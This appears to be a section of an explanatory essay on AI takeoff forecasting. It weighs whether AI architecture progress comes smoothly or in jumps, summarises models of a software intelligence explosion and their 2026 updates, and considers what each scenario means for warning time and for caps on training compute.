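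Anthropic has its own measure, which isn't directly comparable. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Anthropic weights tasks by the time people would spend on them, and Claude itself provides some of the ratings.

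Choosing a new research direction is further from what these figures measure. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. One of METR's November tests called for this sort of judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation differs from designing an architecture, and AI judgement looks better in other tests. In TasteVal, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts once it had a clear goal.

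### Has AI changed the architecture?

In its published reports, neither company credits AI with a new architecture for its main models. The closest evidence is the statement from OpenAI's researchers that Codex helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those insights could be about the architecture, but could equally be about the training data, the optimizer or the stability of large training runs.

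The forecast by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that the biggest discoveries haven't happened yet. He writes in the post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. He would probably not put that avalanche in the future if OpenAI already saw the 2026 improvements as one.

The lack of a reported discovery is only weak evidence that none has been made. A better architecture could help other developers, so Anthropic would have redacted it from METR's assessment, and OpenAI would have had the same reason to leave it out of its reports. Outside researchers can study the architectures of published models such as Qwen3-Next, but not those of the models with the fastest measured progress.

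The loss curves can't show whether an architecture has changed either. If OpenAI had replaced half the layers of GPT-6.2 with something new, its loss could be the same as that of a larger ordinary transformer. To distinguish these cases, a company could train the old and new designs at several sizes on the same data and publish their compute-equivalent gains. It could also say who or what proposed each important change. OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have much of this information already, but publishing it would disclose more than a loss curve does.

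## What smooth or sudden design progress would mean for takeoff forecasts

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published figures don't show whether they have changed their architectures, so takeoff forecasters have to make an assumption about architectural jumps. The best-known models assume none. They can still predict a very fast takeoff, because a smooth curve can be steep. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, by Tom Davidson, measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20% of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Even without a discontinuity, Davidson put the chance of this taking less than a year at about 15%, and less than five years at about 60%.

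### The case for continuity

A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so it tends to come first. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. It argues that before anyone builds AGI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse system, which will already be transforming the economy.

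Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives Christiano's testable prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so this takeoff is slow only compared with doubling in one year. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

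Most technologies combine many smaller inventions, and a product that lacks a few of them usually still works. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives guns as an example. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The 15th-century arquebus, a predecessor of muskets and rifles, did more damage than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate.

The same essay describes two kinds of exception. Sometimes so few people work on a problem that one group can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did with aircraft. In other cases nothing works until every part is in place, as with a nuclear chain reaction. The first exception hardly fits AI as a whole, which attracts enormous investment, but it could fit an alternative to the transformer that almost nobody is studying.

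Christiano's argument can hold even if the landscape has fitness valleys. Suppose the current design scores 10 and a very different design can score up to 15. The first team to cross the valley will probably arrive at a version that scores 11 or 12, because there are more ways to get a new design partly right than completely right. The design changes a lot in one step, but the score then rises gradually as people improve it.

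Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument about fragile designs, which stop working after a slight change. Every design similar to a fragile one fails, so a local search can find the fragile design only by starting there. Shah thinks that a sudden takeoff would need a fragile design, and that trial-and-error research is unlikely to find one because it is a kind of local search.

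This is a good argument against isolated peaks, but a weaker one against a broad hill on the far side of a valley, because many designs there work well. A team that crosses the valley by making several changes at once could land anywhere on the hill and climb from there.

### The case for jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points to the emergence of human intelligence. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains and share most of their DNA, but only humans developed science and industry. In 2008 he suggested that general intelligence may have a critical threshold, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes this as a possible "secret sauce" of intelligence, which would let whoever found it advance very quickly.

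Christiano replies that evolution selected our ancestors for having surviving offspring, not for developing technology. AI developers continually select for useful abilities, so they should notice and improve early, weak versions of them. He thinks that if breeders spent thousands of generations selecting monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than humans did. Nobody can run that experiment, so the human case remains a single example that both sides can explain.

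Progress might also speed up suddenly under constant selection if a small design change has a large effect. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *f*, the skill lasts for about 1/(1 − *f*) learners before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore greatly increase what a group can accumulate. Developers can also overlook a simple improvement for a long time. Many AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them in 1969.

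The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis argues that invention, unlike evolution, is a discrete search. Evolution works through small changes in DNA, and every organism along the way has to survive. Inventors made the aeroplane and the nuclear bomb by combining ideas from other lines of work, not by gradually modifying carriages or TNT, and the results replaced the existing technology. Ruthenis expects AGI to come in the same way from a currently unpopular line of research.

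One critic of this argument pointed to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the training time by a factor of 15 through 21 separate innovations, which affected nearly every part of the model. Ruthenis and this critic came to agree that a new technology often does not descend from the one it replaces. But performance may hardly jump when the new technology takes over. The cars of about 1910 were only a little better than horses. Ruthenis guesses that a new kind of technology starts out bad, people tinker with prototypes, and it reaches the market as soon as it is slightly better than the old kind. If so, Ruthenis can be right about how people invent things even if Christiano is right about how performance changes.

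Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, describes how AI might advance without such a gradual entry. He thinks there is a fairly simple kind of AI, closer to how the brain learns, that nobody has discovered yet. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human text, so even early ones could write passable sentences. A brain-like system would learn differently and might do nothing impressive until most of its design was right. Going from the first impressive version to a superhuman one would then take little further work.

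The main reply is that developers could train an early brain-like system on human text too. Then it would be useful, and investors and rivals would notice it, sooner. The suddenness of Byrnes's scenario therefore depends on whether a half-finished version can benefit from imitating human text.

### A billion-dollar architecture search

Around 2019, Shah and a critic discussed online whether automated architecture search could cause a sudden takeoff. The critic imagined an AI company that spends $1 billion on one search over a slightly new space of designs. The search finds an architecture that becomes an AGI after training, although no earlier search had come close.

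Shah asked how the search could find such a fragile design. The critic replied that the design needn't be fragile, and that the search could improve gradually and pass through several designs that are almost AGI. The change would still look sudden to the world, because all of those designs would appear within a single run.

Shah then asked why a company would spend $1 billion on a search without first trying one for $10 million. The critic conceded that the company would probably run smaller searches first, perhaps including one for $100 million just before, but saw no strong reason to think that the $100 million search would produce something close to AGI.

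Shah answered that designs nearly as good as a particular one should be many orders of magnitude more common, so a search with a tenth of the budget should find one of them. If an architecture has 1,000 settings with ten options each, for example, a particular combination is only one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs. Extra searching also brings diminishing returns. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 100 random designs scores 0.990 on average and the best of 1,000 scores 0.999.

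The critic objected that real searches aren't random. An evolutionary search might pass through an almost-AGI design on the way to an AGI, and a lucky run might end at a much better local optimum than most. Shah accepted that the larger search could pass through almost-AGI designs, but said the smaller one would have found some of them too.

They also disagreed about past trends. Shah noted that spending more on architecture search had brought only small improvements. The critic replied that a forecast based on trends up to 2011 would have missed the deep learning boom. Shah responded that researchers had suddenly begun to use much more computation, so a forecast based on computation instead of time would probably have done well.

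Shah's argument works if getting most of a design right earns most of the score. It fails in a landscape like the three-switch cliff from the section on search algorithms, where correcting only some of the switches does not raise the score and elitist search needs 2.65 million trials on average. If an AGI architecture needed three linked changes like these, and $1 billion paid for 2.65 million trials, finding it by elitist search would cost $1 billion on average.

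| Budget | Trials | Chance of finding the design |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 26,500 | 1% |
| $100 million | 265,000 | 10% |
| $1 billion | 2.65 million | 63% |

A failed $100 million search would end at the edge of the cliff, with no sign that anything better was near. The company has about an 11% chance of finding the design in one of the two smaller searches, before it spends $1 billion. The architecture benchmarks look more like Shah's landscape than the cliff, but they cover only designs close to ones people had already found.

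### Forecasts based on returns to research

In 2008 Yudkowsky also argued that once AI does the work of improving AI, progress should either peter out or explode, because an exact balance would be a coincidence. Forecasters now express this with *r*, the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software "doubles" when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI.

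Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates *r* with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month on fixed hardware. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how fast the work gets harder:

- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows down, and *r* is about 0.6.
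- If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and *r* is about 1.7. On paper it would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop it first.

The dividing line is *r* = 1. In image recognition, where the data are best, Epoch AI estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI research on fixed hardware is between 0.5 and 2, so they can't say with confidence whether *r* is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that such estimates rest on weak data and badly specified models, and that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question.

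Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned this idea into a simulation. It starts when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. Leaving out constants, the equations are:

*dS/dt* = *R*^λ · *S*^(1−β), *R* = *L*^α · *C*^(1−α), *L* = *S*

*S* is the level of software, and *R* is the research input, which combines labour *L* with experimental compute *C*. Labour grows with software because AI does the research, while *C* stays fixed. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

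Substituting the second and third equations into the first gives a growth rate proportional to *S*^(αλ−β). Progress accelerates if *r* = αλ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by 2^(β−αλ). With Davidson and Houlden's central values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. The simulation also lowers *r* steadily to zero as software approaches an assumed limit.

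Davidson and Houlden reached the value of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch AI's 1.4. They first raised it to about 4, because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, then lowered it to account for fixed computation and for easy improvements running out. One of these cuts, from 3 to 1.7, reflects the possibility that past researchers found new methods partly because each generation of hardware let them work at a scale nobody had tried.

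Across many runs with different inputs, the simulation gave roughly a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress in that time.

With the central value for every input, full automation initially makes software progress eight times as fast. Applying the formulas step by step gives about 26 doublings in the first year, compared with four a year before automation. That equals 6.5 years of software progress at the earlier rate, or a little over three years of overall AI progress, since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to computation. The feedback loop adds little in this case. Progress peaks after eight doublings, when it is only about 16% faster than at the start of full automation, and then slows.

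### Where a jump would enter

Both models assume smooth progress. Eth and Davidson stress that their analysis doesn't depend on discontinuous jumps. Davidson and Houlden don't model a radical paradigm shift, and they think this leads them to underestimate how likely extreme outcomes are. They write that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift.

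In the simulation, a new architecture could either add many doublings at once or increase *r* by raising the limit and making improvements easy to find again.

Before automation, 12 doublings of software progress take three years. In the central simulation, ordinary improvements deliver the first 12 doublings in about four months, so a discovery that added 12 doublings at once and changed nothing else would bring later events forward by only about four months. A discovery worth three years of progress at the new, faster rate would need to add 96 doublings, but software reaches its limit after 44 in the simulation. In a takeoff this fast, raising that limit would matter more than the size of a new architecture's initial jump.

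A company also has to train a model before it can benefit from a new architecture. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) estimates that training a new top model takes about three months, and gives this as one reason not to expect an extremely sudden change. But a better architecture can shorten the delay. If the architecture has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, a company can match its old model in nine days instead of 90, or train for 30 days and get the equivalent of more than three times the old model's training compute.

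### Davidson's update from the 2026 measurements

After METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, Davidson (2026) reconsidered the feedback loop one link at a time in *Updates from METR report*.

| Link in the loop | How much stronger it looks to Davidson |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger |
| More labour increases the total research effort | Slightly stronger |
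| More research effort makes AI more capable | A bit stronger |

The link from capability to labour changes the most. Anthropic's AI seems to provide much more research labour than Davidson would have expected from about two years' improvement in capability scores.

Extra labour could still add little to total effort, because experiments need computation as well as ideas. Progress sped up without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps but doesn't rule out the more moderate view that computation will limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Davidson also allows that many new methods may depend on larger training runs.

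The link from effort to capability looks stronger because some of the speed-up seems to have come from improvements being easier to find. Anyone who doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up has reason to raise their estimate of this link more. Davidson concludes that progress is now more likely to keep accelerating after full automation, though it still might not.

A sudden jump would make it hard to measure how much capability research effort produces. If one lucky discovery caused much of the improvement in 2026, research would look more productive than it normally is, and a forecast that extended that rate would be too high. The same would happen if OpenAI applied two years of delayed research at once, as gw suggests. A few years without a jump could cause the opposite error, by making research look less productive than it is over the long run.

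### How often jumps would arrive

If jumps arrive at random at an average rate of *k* a year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*kt*). At an average of one jump a decade (*k* = 0.1), the chance of at least one in three years is 26%.

Now suppose that automation makes research ten times as fast, and count a discovery as a jump if it would have been one at the old rate of progress. The result depends on what was holding jumps back:

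| Situation | Jumps a year | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Research at its old speed | 0.1 | 26% |
| Ten times as fast, and all jumps speed up equally | 1 | 95% |
| Ten times as fast, but half of all jumps need larger training runs | 0.55 | 81% |
| Ten times as fast, but all jumps need larger training runs | 0.1 | 26% |

In the second row, the search needs as many experiments as before to jump across a fitness valley, but it does 30 years of research in three. Jumps can therefore become more frequent per year even if AI agents are no more inventive than the researchers they replace. To tell whether the agents are more inventive, you would have to count jumps per experiment.

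In the last row, faster research doesn't help because each new method must wait for a training run large enough to show its advantage. The figure stays near 26% only if computation keeps growing at its old rate. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a survey in which the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test, so some waiting seems likely. Forethought describes this as a series of pools of possible methods, each opening when training runs reach a certain size. The next pool could be richer or poorer than the last, so past progress is a weak guide to what larger runs will reveal.

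The rate of 0.1 a year is also very uncertain. It is roughly what you get by counting the transformer as the only jump in about ten years. One event in ten years is statistically compatible with rates from about 0.003 to 0.56 a year, so the 26% could be anywhere from 1% to 81%.

### Four outcomes

Whether designs improve smoothly or in jumps is a separate question from whether research speeds up, so there are four combinations:

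| Outcome | Warning time | Usefulness of trends | Lead one developer could gain | Effect of a cap on training compute or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, steady research speed | Years | High | Small | A compute cap weakens slowly. A loss cap works if someone measures loss regularly. |
| Smooth, accelerating research | Months | High only if the forecast includes the acceleration | Large, because a short head start contains years of progress | A compute cap soon goes out of date. A loss cap needs frequent checks. |
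| Jumps, steady research speed | Very little before a jump, but years between jumps | High between jumps, none at a jump | Large until others copy the design | A compute cap stops only jumps that need large runs. One run can overshoot a loss cap. |
| Jumps, accelerating research | Weeks or months at most | Low | Largest, because the leader may find another jump before others catch up | The same as with steady research, but with less time to change the rules. |

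If design progress is smooth but ten times faster than before, a trend that used to give two years' warning would give roughly ten weeks. If progress comes in jumps, the only warning may be the time between a company's first promising small experiments and the end of its first large training run. Other companies and governments would get even that warning only if the company told them.

A developer can get far ahead without a jump. If two companies are six months apart and both improve at ten times the old speed, the leader is ahead by five years of progress at the old rate. When progress comes in jumps, the lead depends on how fast rivals can copy them. If copying takes six months and only the leader makes jumps, the chance that it makes another before the others catch up is 5% at a rate of 0.1 jumps a year and 39% at one a year.

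The effect of a cap on training computation depends heavily on whether new methods need large runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. The proposal assumes that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After five years, a run at the limit would achieve what now takes a run 243 times as large, so the proposal also calls for restrictions on research. If most improvements appear only in larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and research would need less restriction.

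A limit on how low pretraining loss can go would cover better architectures as well as bigger runs, but a company learns a model's exact loss only by training it. If progress is smooth, even at OpenAI's 2026 rate, regulators could have months of warning before a model reaches the limit. A new architecture could pass it in one run. To prevent that, a company could train the new design at several small sizes and estimate the full run's loss in advance. Even then, the limit would miss most of what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining.

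Some proposals would let training runs grow while slowing research on methods. One such plan, *AI 2040*, would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035. Forethought expects this approach to work badly if the advantage of new methods grows with computation, because larger runs would then make those methods easier to notice.
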